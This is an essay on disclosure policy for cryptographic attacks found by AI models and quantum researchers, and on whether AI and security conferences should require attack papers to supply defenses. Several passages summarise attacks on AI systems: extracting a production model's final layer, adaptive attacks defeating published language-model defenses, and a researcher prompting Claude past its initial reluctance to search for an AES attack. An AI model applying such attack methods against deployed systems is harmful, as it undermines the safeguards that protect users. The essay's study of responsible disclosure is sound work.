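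Google's compromise, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), appeared on March 31. It estimated that the whole attack would need either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the computer's error-corrected memory, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. On one common type of hardware, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. It could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key is revealed. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

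Google left the circuits, the sequences of operations that would carry out the attack, out of the paper and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This one showed that Google had circuits of a stated size that correctly performed the attack's most computationally demanding step on thousands of random inputs.

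Babbush and colleagues had previously published full details of attacks on RSA, but they now thought such details could help hostile groups. They still wanted to publish the computing resources an attack would need, because people who overestimated them might delay switching to safer cryptography. They also wanted to prove their estimate, because an unsupported claim that Bitcoin was in danger could itself damage confidence in the currency. They compared their decision to withhold the details to the longer embargoes that software researchers allow for flaws that are hard to fix.

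*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other research teams to do the same and advised cryptocurrency users to stop reusing vulnerable wallet addresses and move to post-quantum cryptography. Google planned to finish its own switch in 2029. Some cryptocurrency users cannot follow the advice because they have lost their keys, and nobody else can move their coins to a safer kind of account. Up to 2.3 million bitcoin may be in vulnerable accounts that nobody uses, in some cases for this reason.

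### A forged proof

To produce the proof, Google wrote a program that ran the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. Two weeks after the paper came out, the security company Trail of Bits used the same program to produce a false proof that it had a circuit with no Toffoli gates.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had found bugs in Google's program, not a better attack. One bug kept the resource-intensive operations out of the count, and another let the circuit take steps that a real quantum computer could not. Google's own verification software accepted the forged proof. Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of the paper on April 15 with the same estimates.

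The forgery shows that readers of such a proof no longer need to take a scientist's word for the result, but still need to know that the software has no serious bugs. Before the fix, a fraudster could have used the same bugs to "prove" that Bitcoin was about to collapse. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for running it. If a laboratory withholds an attack and offers a proof instead, it should at least publish all the software that checks the proof.

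### An open reconstruction in two months

On June 1, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on being the first to match Google's hidden circuits. Schrottenloher described his design in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) and published the code.

Both teams worked on point addition, which the attack repeats 28 times. Schrottenloher gives the number of Toffoli gates in the whole attack as 28 × (3 × 2^16 + *Q*), where *Q* is the number of gates in one point addition. The term 3 × 2^16, or about 197,000, is the number of gates used for table lookups each time.

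| Circuit | Qubits for one point addition | Gates for one point addition | Gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

The whole attack needs about 16 more qubits than one point addition. Google's published totals of 90 million and 70 million gates are upper limits, so they are higher than the totals in the table. Schrottenloher needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google and about 10% fewer gates for the whole attack.

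Four months before the March paper, Google's researchers had given him a good start by publishing a more efficient way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer, as part of work on a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the part of a point addition that uses the most computing resources. According to Gidney, the team knew that anyone who read the earlier paper could work out the secret circuits, and did not expect them to stay secret through the year. "The problem with secrets is that, like lies, they're contagious," he wrote, because keeping the circuits secret would have meant withholding the multiplication method too.

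Others soon improved on Google's circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents tried to build a point-addition circuit with as few qubits and gates as possible. The organizers scored each circuit by multiplying the two numbers. By July 26, the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, and its score was half that of Google's. The comparison is not exact, because the contest set a slightly easier task. A version adapted for the real attack used 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and *ECDSA.Fail*.

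### Gidney's case for open publication

Gidney concluded that the proof had negligible benefits and many drawbacks. "We should just publish openly," he wrote. He gave three reasons to expect other secrets of this kind to fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and he said the contest was a direct result of Google's paper. Merely knowing that a solution exists can also help someone find it. Finally, a proof identifies the people who know the secret, so a criminal or a government could threaten them.

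His argument about how long secrets last is convincing. To protect anyone, the circuits had to stay secret until most people had switched to post-quantum cryptography, which will take years, but they stayed secret for only two months. No quantum computer could have run them during that time, so the delay probably prevented no attacks.

The experiment provided weaker evidence that the proof harmed defenders. They mainly needed to know what resources the attack would require, and the proof told them that in March. With open circuits they could also check the estimate themselves, which Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, considers important for planning. The experiment was also a weak test of secrecy, because Google had already published the main idea. A laboratory that had published nothing related might keep a result secret for longer,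 but it could not publish useful work on neighboring problems.

Trail of Bits raised a different objection, arguing that a zero-knowledge proof can show people that a fix is urgent but cannot replace publishing the details later, as software researchers usually do.

### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and reduced AES

On July 28, Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had developed. It released the full papers and, for one attack, working demonstration code. This was safe because neither attack affected a system in use.

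The more serious attack was on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had reviewed HAWK in public for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduces the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they are much weaker than their designers had thought.

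Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, giving them four to eight weeks' notice. It also consulted academics to confirm the findings and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. It informed NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore the intended level of security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the attack would change the standardization process.

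The attack on AES, probably the most widely used method of encrypting data, was further from practical use. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only on a weakened form with seven. Researchers study weakened forms to gauge the full version's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing with the same key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

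A strict pairing requirement would have made little sense for HAWK. Nobody had installed it, so no patch was needed. NIST could protect future users by rejecting HAWK or asking for larger keys, but it had to know about the attack to do so. Publishing everything was therefore the most useful thing Anthropic could do for defenders, and attackers gained almost nothing from it.

Publication also let outsiders check the results, which they cannot do when a company withholds an attack. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run it. Two Anthropic researchers who were not experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack.

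Anthropic recognized that it had published an easy case. It called for academics, companies and governments to help decide what researchers should do if a model found an attack on cryptography already in use, and had to make that decision itself within months.

### A warning without an attack

The December warnings followed another publication that caused confusion. In late November, Anthropic published theoretical results on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It said the results had no practical effect on current security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The finding therefore concerned the new standards meant to be the remedy, as the cryptographer Ben-Sasson explained to general readers in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the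 US government before publication.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in a separate warning on December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's concern that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

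In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several algorithms, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them. The government had never approved these algorithms for its most sensitive systems. For systems that could not switch yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

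Government agencies already had deadlines for switching. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June order that requires them to move important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. They have until 2035 to move everything else.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

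The statement did not name an algorithm, describe a method or give exact dates for the companies' discoveries. It said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but did not otherwise explain how serious they were. The companies restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

### What people assumed instead

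On December 6, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the disclosure process messy and confusing. Some people had confused the lattice papers with the unpublished discovery. Others feared that RSA or elliptic curves were completely broken, or that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Neither the companies nor the government had given enough detail to confirm or rule out these claims. News outlets added to the alarm. Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) quoted the NSA accurately, but its headline claimed much more than the NSA had said.

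On December 7, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarized a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic had reportedly found it in October, and OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. Neither company had confirmed this in the joint statement, so security teams had to decide whether to act on anonymous claims.

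The government also wanted to slow the research itself. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused this work at the government's request. Some officials feared that China could steal the results. Mowshowitz mocks the resulting national strategy as a pause combined with "cryptic announcements about unknown breakthroughs while urging us to upgrade our systems."

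Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had argued against slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She favored careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume such discoveries would stay in one country or a few laboratories. She argued that testing cryptography makes it stronger and that stopping legitimate research would not stop adversaries. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing, but she wanted organizations to prepare faster and build adaptable defenses.

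Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement. Her argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, since defenders cannot prepare for those that only an adversary has found, but it does not settle how much to publish about them. If other groups will soon find the same weakness, secrecy gains little time, but the companies may still need it.

### What defenders can do with only the remedy

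Defenders can do a lot without knowing the attack. An organization can list every system that uses the old algorithms, order equipment that supports the new ones, and begin with the data that must stay secret longest. The switch was already necessary because of quantum computers, so the work will not be wasted even if the December findings turn out to be minor.

Organizations can also respond to the doubts about lattices by making their systems flexible, as Goldwasser recommends, so they can replace an algorithm without replacing the hardware. Where the software supports it, they can use an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

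Defenders who don't know what the weakness is cannot update the most exposed systems first. Suppose a hospital has 300 devices and can update ten a month, and the secret weakness affects 100 of them. If the hospital knew which 100, it could protect them all in ten months. Updating the devices in random order would protect only about a third of the vulnerable ones in that time, and it would probably take almost 30 months to reach the last one.

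Without the name of the algorithm, the hospital also cannot judge a temporary fix. Larger RSA keys would be a reasonable stopgap if the weakness is only in elliptic curves. If the weakness is in RSA, the value of larger keys would depend on how quickly the attack gets harder as keys get longer, which the companies have not revealed. The hospital also cannot look for signs of an attack or calculate how much a delay would cost.

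Later updates cannot protect encrypted data that someone has already copied. If someone copied a patient's encrypted file in November, switching to stronger encryption in 2027 will protect new files but not that copy. The hospital could warn the patient or change any passwords in the file, but only if it knew the file's encryption was weak.

Naming the affected algorithm would have let defenders know what to update first, and it would have revealed much less than publishing the method. Most public-key cryptography on the internet uses either RSA or elliptic curves, so attackers already had few candidates to consider. The strongest reason for withholding the name was that it could cause panic, especially among cryptocurrency owners, who often can't recover stolen money. But withholding it caused alarm about both systems. Once newspapers had named elliptic curves, an official confirmation or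 denial would probably have helped defenders more than attackers.

The companies could also have asked a trusted group of outside cryptographers to examine the attack in confidence and publish a short verdict. The verdict could cover which algorithms to replace first, whether larger keys help, and roughly how long an attack would take. Anthropic had consulted such a group about its lattice results. The public would have to trust the group's judgment, but the verdict would not depend on complicated proof software and, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, could include advice.

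### Whether the announcement helps attackers

Announcing that an attack exists helps attackers somewhat, even if the method is withheld. Researchers choose problems partly by how likely they are to succeed, and an announcement shows that success is possible. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

Anthropic's work on AES suggests that the same doubt can hold back AI models. At first, Claude would not look for a better attack and wrote that AES was too well studied to leave anything easy to find. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems because they think the problems are impossible. With a few more messages telling it to aim for something new, Claude found the central idea of its attack within days. The researcher did not know that a better attack existed, but after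 December 5, anyone who asks a model to look for weaknesses in widely used cryptography can truthfully say that other models have found some.

How much an announcement helps other researchers depends on its detail. Google specified the curve, the step it had improved and the exact computing resources required, so others knew what to aim for and could tell when they had matched it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much less detail, revealing that the weaknesses were mathematical, that AI had found them and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. By comparison, Project Zero's early notices name the affected product.

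Whether an announcement is worth the risk depends on how much faster it makes defenders move. In a hypothetical case, a hostile group has a 2% chance each month of finding the weakness on its own, and the announcement raises this to 6%. An organization that would otherwise have taken 36 months to switch might respond in several ways.

| Situation | Months to switch | Chance that the group finds the attack first |
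|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 36 | 52% |
| Announcement, very fast response | 7 | 35% |
| Announcement, moderate response | 18 | 67% |
| Announcement, no change of plan | 36 | 89% |

In this example, the announcement makes an organization safer only if it can finish applying the fix within about a year. Anthropic and OpenAI, which plan to finish by mid-2027, would benefit. A hospital with old equipment and a small budget might not, and a bitcoin owner who has lost the key to their account would not. The announcement therefore helps the best-prepared organizations most, including the companies that issued it, unless governments and suppliers help the slower ones catch up.

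The case for the announcement is stronger if hostile groups would soon find the weakness anyway. If their monthly chance of finding it was already 5%, and the announcement raised it only to 6%, an organization would be safer if it finished its switch in 29 months instead of 36. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and if the New York Times report is right, OpenAI needed only about a month to reproduce most of Anthropic's result. This suggests that the chance is high for a laboratory with the best models, though it may be much lower for a criminal group without one.

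## Conference rules: what authors of AI attack papers must supply

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much to reveal about their cryptographic findings. But a university researcher who finds a way to attack an AI system normally submits a paper to a conference, where other researchers decide whether to accept it. Computer scientists' careers depend on these acceptances, so conferences could enforce a pairing requirement without a new law.

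In 2026, none of five leading conferences required attack papers to provide a defense. Two cover AI in general: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The other three are security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS).

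### What the five conferences require

Security conferences are strictest about notification. USENIX expects researchers to tell whoever can fix a flaw as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if they have not done so before submitting and cannot give a convincing reason. For a flaw that affects many organizations, it suggests going through a coordinator such as CISA. IEEE S&P gives researchers until the deadline for answering reviewers' questions and makes exceptions only in unusual situations. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* refers authors to USENIX's ethics policy.

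These rules require authors to notify the affected company before submitting, but not to wait for a fix. A researcher who writes to the company the day before submitting meets the deadline, even if the company never replies. USENIX also asks authors to report whom they told and what happened.

The conferences differ more in how much they require authors to say about possible harm. USENIX requires every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to a page. Authors must consider everyone the work could affect, describe the harms they have reduced and those they have not, and explain why they decided to publish. USENIX reminds them that the right decision is sometimes not to publish. IEEE S&P also requires an ethics section, but authors with nothing to report can write "None." ACM CCS requires an ethics section only for papers that raise ethical concerns, such as those analyzing flaws in real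 systems.

Rules on sharing code can work against the aim of pairing, because the code for an attack paper may be a working attack. USENIX asks for code and data when authors submit the paper, and ACM CCS asks for them within three days, so that reviewers can check the results. Both allow exceptions for dangerous material. USENIX accepts that authors may need to keep a method from attackers "before defenses are deployed," and ACM CCS encourages authors to provide a partial or redacted version instead. The paper can then be published while the code stays private, which is a simpler version of the arrangement *Science* accepted for the redesigned toxins. However, USENIX rejects papers that withhold material without a satisfactory reason.

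In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, alongside the final version. If a reviewer persuades an attack paper's authors to remove a dangerous detail, readers can still find it in the original unless the organizers make an exception.

NeurIPS (2026) comes closest to requiring a defense. Under its code of ethics, researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities "should take concrete steps to recommend or implement" protections, and the organizers can reject a paper that violates the code. But authors can comply by only recommending protections, and one sentence advising companies to monitor their systems might be enough.

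NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist, whose wording on defenses has weakened. NeurIPS (2022) told authors who identified a possible harm that they "should" discuss ways to reduce it, such as publishing defenses along with attacks, but the 2026 version tells them that they "could." NeurIPS rejects a paper unread if the checklist is missing, but answering "no" to a question is generally acceptable.

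ICML's *Research Ethics* strongly encourages authors to propose ways of reducing the risks they identify "whenever feasible." ICML does not expect them to fully address speculative misuse of general-purpose methods.

| Conference in 2026 | Discuss harms | Notify those who can fix a flaw | Share code and data | Supply a defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist question | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure | Encouraged | Not required, but authors should recommend or implement protections against security risks |
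| ICML | Statement required, though a stock sentence is often enough | No specific rule | Experiments must be reproducible | Not required, but strongly encouraged when feasible |
| USENIX | Appendix required from every paper | On discovery, unless authors justify a delay | Required at submission, with exceptions | Not required |
| IEEE S&P | Section required, which may say "None" | By the deadline for answering reviewers | Strongly encouraged | Not required |
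| ACM CCS | Section required if the work raises concerns | Follows USENIX's policy | Required within three days, with exceptions | Not required |

The history of the security conferences helps explain why they ask for notification and not for defenses. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) draws on 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX first mentioned ethics in its 2013 call, in a single sentence. Interviewees most often traced the later growth of ethics committees to a 2021 controversy in which researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project without its consent. Critics objected to how the researchers had treated people during the experiment, and publishing a defense with the paper would not have addressed that objection.

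### Required statements and empty compliance

In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, good and bad, including misuse. It later introduced a checklist, and authors no longer have to write a separate section (NeurIPS, 2021). Ashurst and colleagues, who collected and analyzed the 2020 statements, concluded in 2022 that such a requirement needs the right incentives and clear guidance to work.

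Outsiders can also use the statements to study what a field cares about. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) used them to examine the values of researchers who attack machine-learning systems. It observed that these researchers did not use attacks meant to do good against a variety of high-profile targets, and attributed this to moral, social and political values rather than scientific ones. An attack meant to do good might alter a person's photographs so that facial recognition software cannot identify the person. Under a simple pairing rule, anyone who published such a tool would also have to publish a way to defeat it, which would help whoever was doing the surveillance.

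ICML still requires an impact statement, but in many cases authors can copy a ready-made sentence saying that their work could have many consequences, none of which needs to be singled out. This is sensible for a paper on, say, faster matrix arithmetic. It also shows how little effort a statement takes when nobody expects much from it. Reviewers can refer a doubtful paper to an ethics committee. The committee can comment, but only the program chairs can reject the paper, and only in extreme cases.

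The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned in 2020 that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to consider a project's effects before starting it, and suggested that they publish the results they expected, including social effects, in advance. In 2021, Partnership on AI recommended that laboratories review a project's possible consequences while it was still under way and commend researchers who identified harmful ones. It also recommended that conferences make engagement with consequences a criterion of peer review. Neither organization proposed that every attack paper come with a defense.

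In 20 interviews by Hantke and colleagues, several researchers feared that more rules would produce a backlash, with authors having language models write their ethics sections. This sample is too small to show how common the view is, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to take part. The first year of compulsory ethics sections at USENIX, in 2025, suggests how authors react to a new requirement. The requirement surprised many of them, and the first-round rejection rate was over 20%, mainly because of missing sections.

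Organizers can easily see whether a section is missing, but a reviewer could need weeks to find out whether a defense works. It would therefore be easier for authors to satisfy the rule with a defense that doesn't work.

### Counting attacks and defenses

In May 2026, Zhang estimated how many defenses researchers publish when conferences do not ask for them. The estimate drew on 16 review papers on AI security, known as systematizations of knowledge, which organize and assess existing research on a subject. Zhang labeled each work they cited as an attack or a defense according to its main contribution, then removed duplicates. This left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers.

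| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| Total | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

The three security conferences with the firmest notification rules also had some of the highest ratios of attack papers to defense papers. The sample had 3.5 attack papers for every defense paper at USENIX, 3.0 at IEEE S&P and 1.95 at ACM CCS. Among AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML both had slightly more defenses than attacks, but at the European Conference on Computer Vision, attacks outnumbered defenses 17 to one. Most of the papers are older than the current notification rules, so these ratios don't show that the rules discourage defensive work.

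The overall ratio of attacks to defenses is a rough guide at best, because it depends heavily on which review papers Zhang included. One review of a particular type of attack cites 172 attacks and five defenses, while another, on methods that guarantee a model's reliability within set limits, cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses. All 16 bibliographies together, with duplicates left in, contain 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the first review lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the second instead raises it to 1.92.

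Zhang accepts that citations show how reviewers represent a field, which may differ from what the field produces. Recent papers are also underrepresented because reviews take time to write. Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15 of another 21 surveys, and the average was 2.15 attacks per defense. The imbalance is therefore not limited to the original sample, although these surveys also rely on citations.

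The labels also limit how well these figures support a pairing rule. When a paper contained both an attack and a defense, Zhang labeled it only by its main contribution. A paper with a serious attack and a useful patch could therefore count as an attack, so the figures do not show how many of the 644 attack papers lacked a countermeasure. Happe and Cito's audit is better evidence on that point, since it found countermeasures in few papers, but it covers only hacking agents. Zhang also counted tools for evading facial recognition as attacks, even though people may use them to protect their privacy.

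### Why defenses are harder to publish

The best explanation for the imbalance is that defense papers have more to prove. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions. Reviewers expect a defense to work on many models and stop every attacker in a broad class, including those who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful.

Suppose a defense has to withstand five kinds of attack and has an independent 80% chance of withstanding each. It has only a 33% chance of withstanding all five. An author who tries five attacks on an equally strong system, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 67% chance that at least one works and can write a paper about that one.

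Cost adds to the difference. Zhang gives the example of attacks that work out a neural network's design from physical signals, such as a chip's power use. A laboratory can carry out these attacks with fairly ordinary equipment, but stopping them may require redesigning the hardware, which universities are less well placed to do. Companies do build defenses but have little reason to publish them, so defenders may look less active in the published record than they are.

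Some people think the shortage of defense papers is the wrong thing to worry about. They say many published defenses never reach a real system because they are slow, expensive or hard to install, and that engineers who could install them would do more good than more papers. Zhang considers this partly right, but a defense that exists only inside one company doesn't help other researchers learn what works, which is a reason to also want public research.

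Zhang asks for better incentives for defensive work but leaves their design to future research and does not propose a mandate. Zhang also does not want fewer attack papers. A pairing rule would go further than Zhang's evidence supports, and it might reduce the number of attack papers by making them harder to publish.

### An attack paper that came out after the fix

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in March 2024, is one of the clearest examples of successful pairing in AI research. It showed that an ordinary customer could recover part of a company's secret model by sending it requests. For less than $20, the researchers extracted the final layer of two of OpenAI's older, smaller models. Most of each model remained secret, but companies had assumed that customers could not copy any of the weights this way.

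Before publishing, the team told the companies it knew to be vulnerable. It got OpenAI's permission before extracting the weights, confirmed the results with the company, and then deleted what it had taken. The paper came out after OpenAI and Google had changed their services to make the attack harder.

As with a good software patch, a few known companies could fix the problem on their own servers. Publication then let other companies check for the same weakness and gave researchers a reason to look for related ones.

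The companies supplied the most important part of the countermeasure, because the authors could suggest defenses but could not change OpenAI's service. A pairing rule should therefore accept a fix made by someone else, or it would exclude one of the best examples of what it is meant to encourage. The team also had connections that most academics lack, since many members worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. A doctoral student writing to the same companies might have waited much longer for an answer.

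### What a mandate would change

A mandate could correct some of the imbalance that Zhang describes. Researchers who have just built an attack understand it better than almost anyone, so they are well placed to test a defense. But they have little reason to spend another three months on one, because the attack alone can get them published and a competing team may finish first. If every major conference required a defense, their competitors would have to spend the time too.

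Requiring a defense in each attack paper could also change what reviewers value. They might accept a modest defense alongside an attack that they would reject as a paper on its own, and more students would learn to build defenses. These would be gains even if most of the defenses were imperfect.

Authors would choose both the attack and the defense, so they could easily pick a defense that stops only the version of the attack in their paper. In 2025, researchers who tested a range of published defenses for language models found that adaptive attacks defeated most of them. Those defenses came from people who had chosen to work on defense, and authors who added one to satisfy a conference would probably do worse.

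Suppose a token defense stops 95% of exact copies of the published attack but only 10% of adapted versions. If 70% of attempts use adapted versions, the defense stops about 36% of all attempts (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10%). A company that saw only the 95% figure in the paper might install the defense and stop looking for a better one. It could then be less safe than if the authors had admitted they had no defense.

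A mandate could also delay warnings. A paper rejected by IEEE S&P cannot be resubmitted there until a year after its original submission. If reviewers rejected an otherwise sound paper because its defense was weak, the authors could lose a year or have to start again at another conference. Meanwhile, companies might keep relying on a safeguard that did not work.

Yet the delay might not keep the attack from anyone, because USENIX, IEEE S&P and ICML all let authors post a preprint during review. A team without a defense could put its attack online the same day and lose only the credit of a conference publication. The conference would not control the preprint's contents or check whether the authors had notified the affected companies. To prevent this, a mandate would need to cover preprints, and conferences would struggle to enforce that against authors who never submit to them.

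A strict rule would mostly burden academics who cannot change a company's system. An outside researcher can find that a commercial chatbot gives dangerous answers, but cannot retrain it or see the filters that check its output. The researcher could build a filter for a small public model and hope that it works on the commercial one. The company's own employees could test a fix on the chatbot itself, so companies could publish on the weaknesses of their products more easily than independent critics could. Companies could also block an embarrassing paper by refusing to help with the fix.

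The right response to some attack papers is to stop using the system they attack. A paper might show that a detector schools use to accuse students can be tricked into flagging honest work or passing dishonest work. Schools could protect students by switching the detector off, but they would need the paper to know they should. Anthropic's attack on the proposed signature standard HAWK was a warning of this kind. Reviewers would have to accept "do not rely on this" as a mitigation, or a mandate would hold back some of the most useful warnings.

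### Other ways to get more defenses

Conferences could get part of the benefit with much less burden by extending notification duties. NeurIPS asks authors to follow the system owner's procedure, and both AI conferences could adopt the firm deadline that IEEE S&P uses. They could also ask for the date of the notice and a summary of the reply, so that reviewers could tell a real attempt from a last-minute email. This would help most with attacks that a single company can fix, such as Carlini's, and less with voice cloning, which has no such fix.

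A second option is to let authors either supply a defense or explain why they have none. The explanation would cover what they tried, why it failed and who might do better. This would be harder to fake than a general impact statement, because reviewers who know the field could judge whether the authors had missed an obvious defense. It would also put failed defenses on record. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested giving authors extra pages for results that did not work out, and NeurIPS now allows submissions whose main contribution is a negative result, though it sets a high bar for them.

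Conferences can also reward defenses separately. USENIX and Meta have offered the Internet Defense Prize since 2014 for research that makes the internet more secure, and winners must provide a working prototype. The judges reward the direction of the research and do not expect a finished product, which suits defenses that still need development. A separate track for defense papers would reach many more researchers than a prize. Its reviewers could ask authors to state clearly which attacks their defense stops, instead of expecting it to stop all of them. Reviewers would still need someone other than the authors to attack each defense, or the track could fill with the same token defenses a mandate would produce.

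People who find an attack often can't fix it, and paying for follow-up work addresses that problem more directly. A funder could pick the most serious attack papers each year and pay another team to build a defense, test it against adaptive attacks and help the affected organizations install it. To use invented figures, grants of $100,000 for 20 papers would cost $2 million a year, a small sum for a large AI company. The money would go to people who had chosen the work and had time to do it. The grants should also cover maintenance, since a defense that nobody updates will stop working as attackers adapt.

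It seems reasonable to require notification and an honest explanation from everyone, and to fund follow-up where the danger is greatest. A strict duty to supply a defense makes more sense for authors who control the affected system, such as a company publishing an attack on its own chatbot. The European and Californian laws on AI-generated content work this way. The university team with a new voice-cloning system would have to warn vulnerable banks, give detector developers sample recordings, and say in the paper whether existing detectors catch them, but it would not have to invent a detector by the submission deadline.
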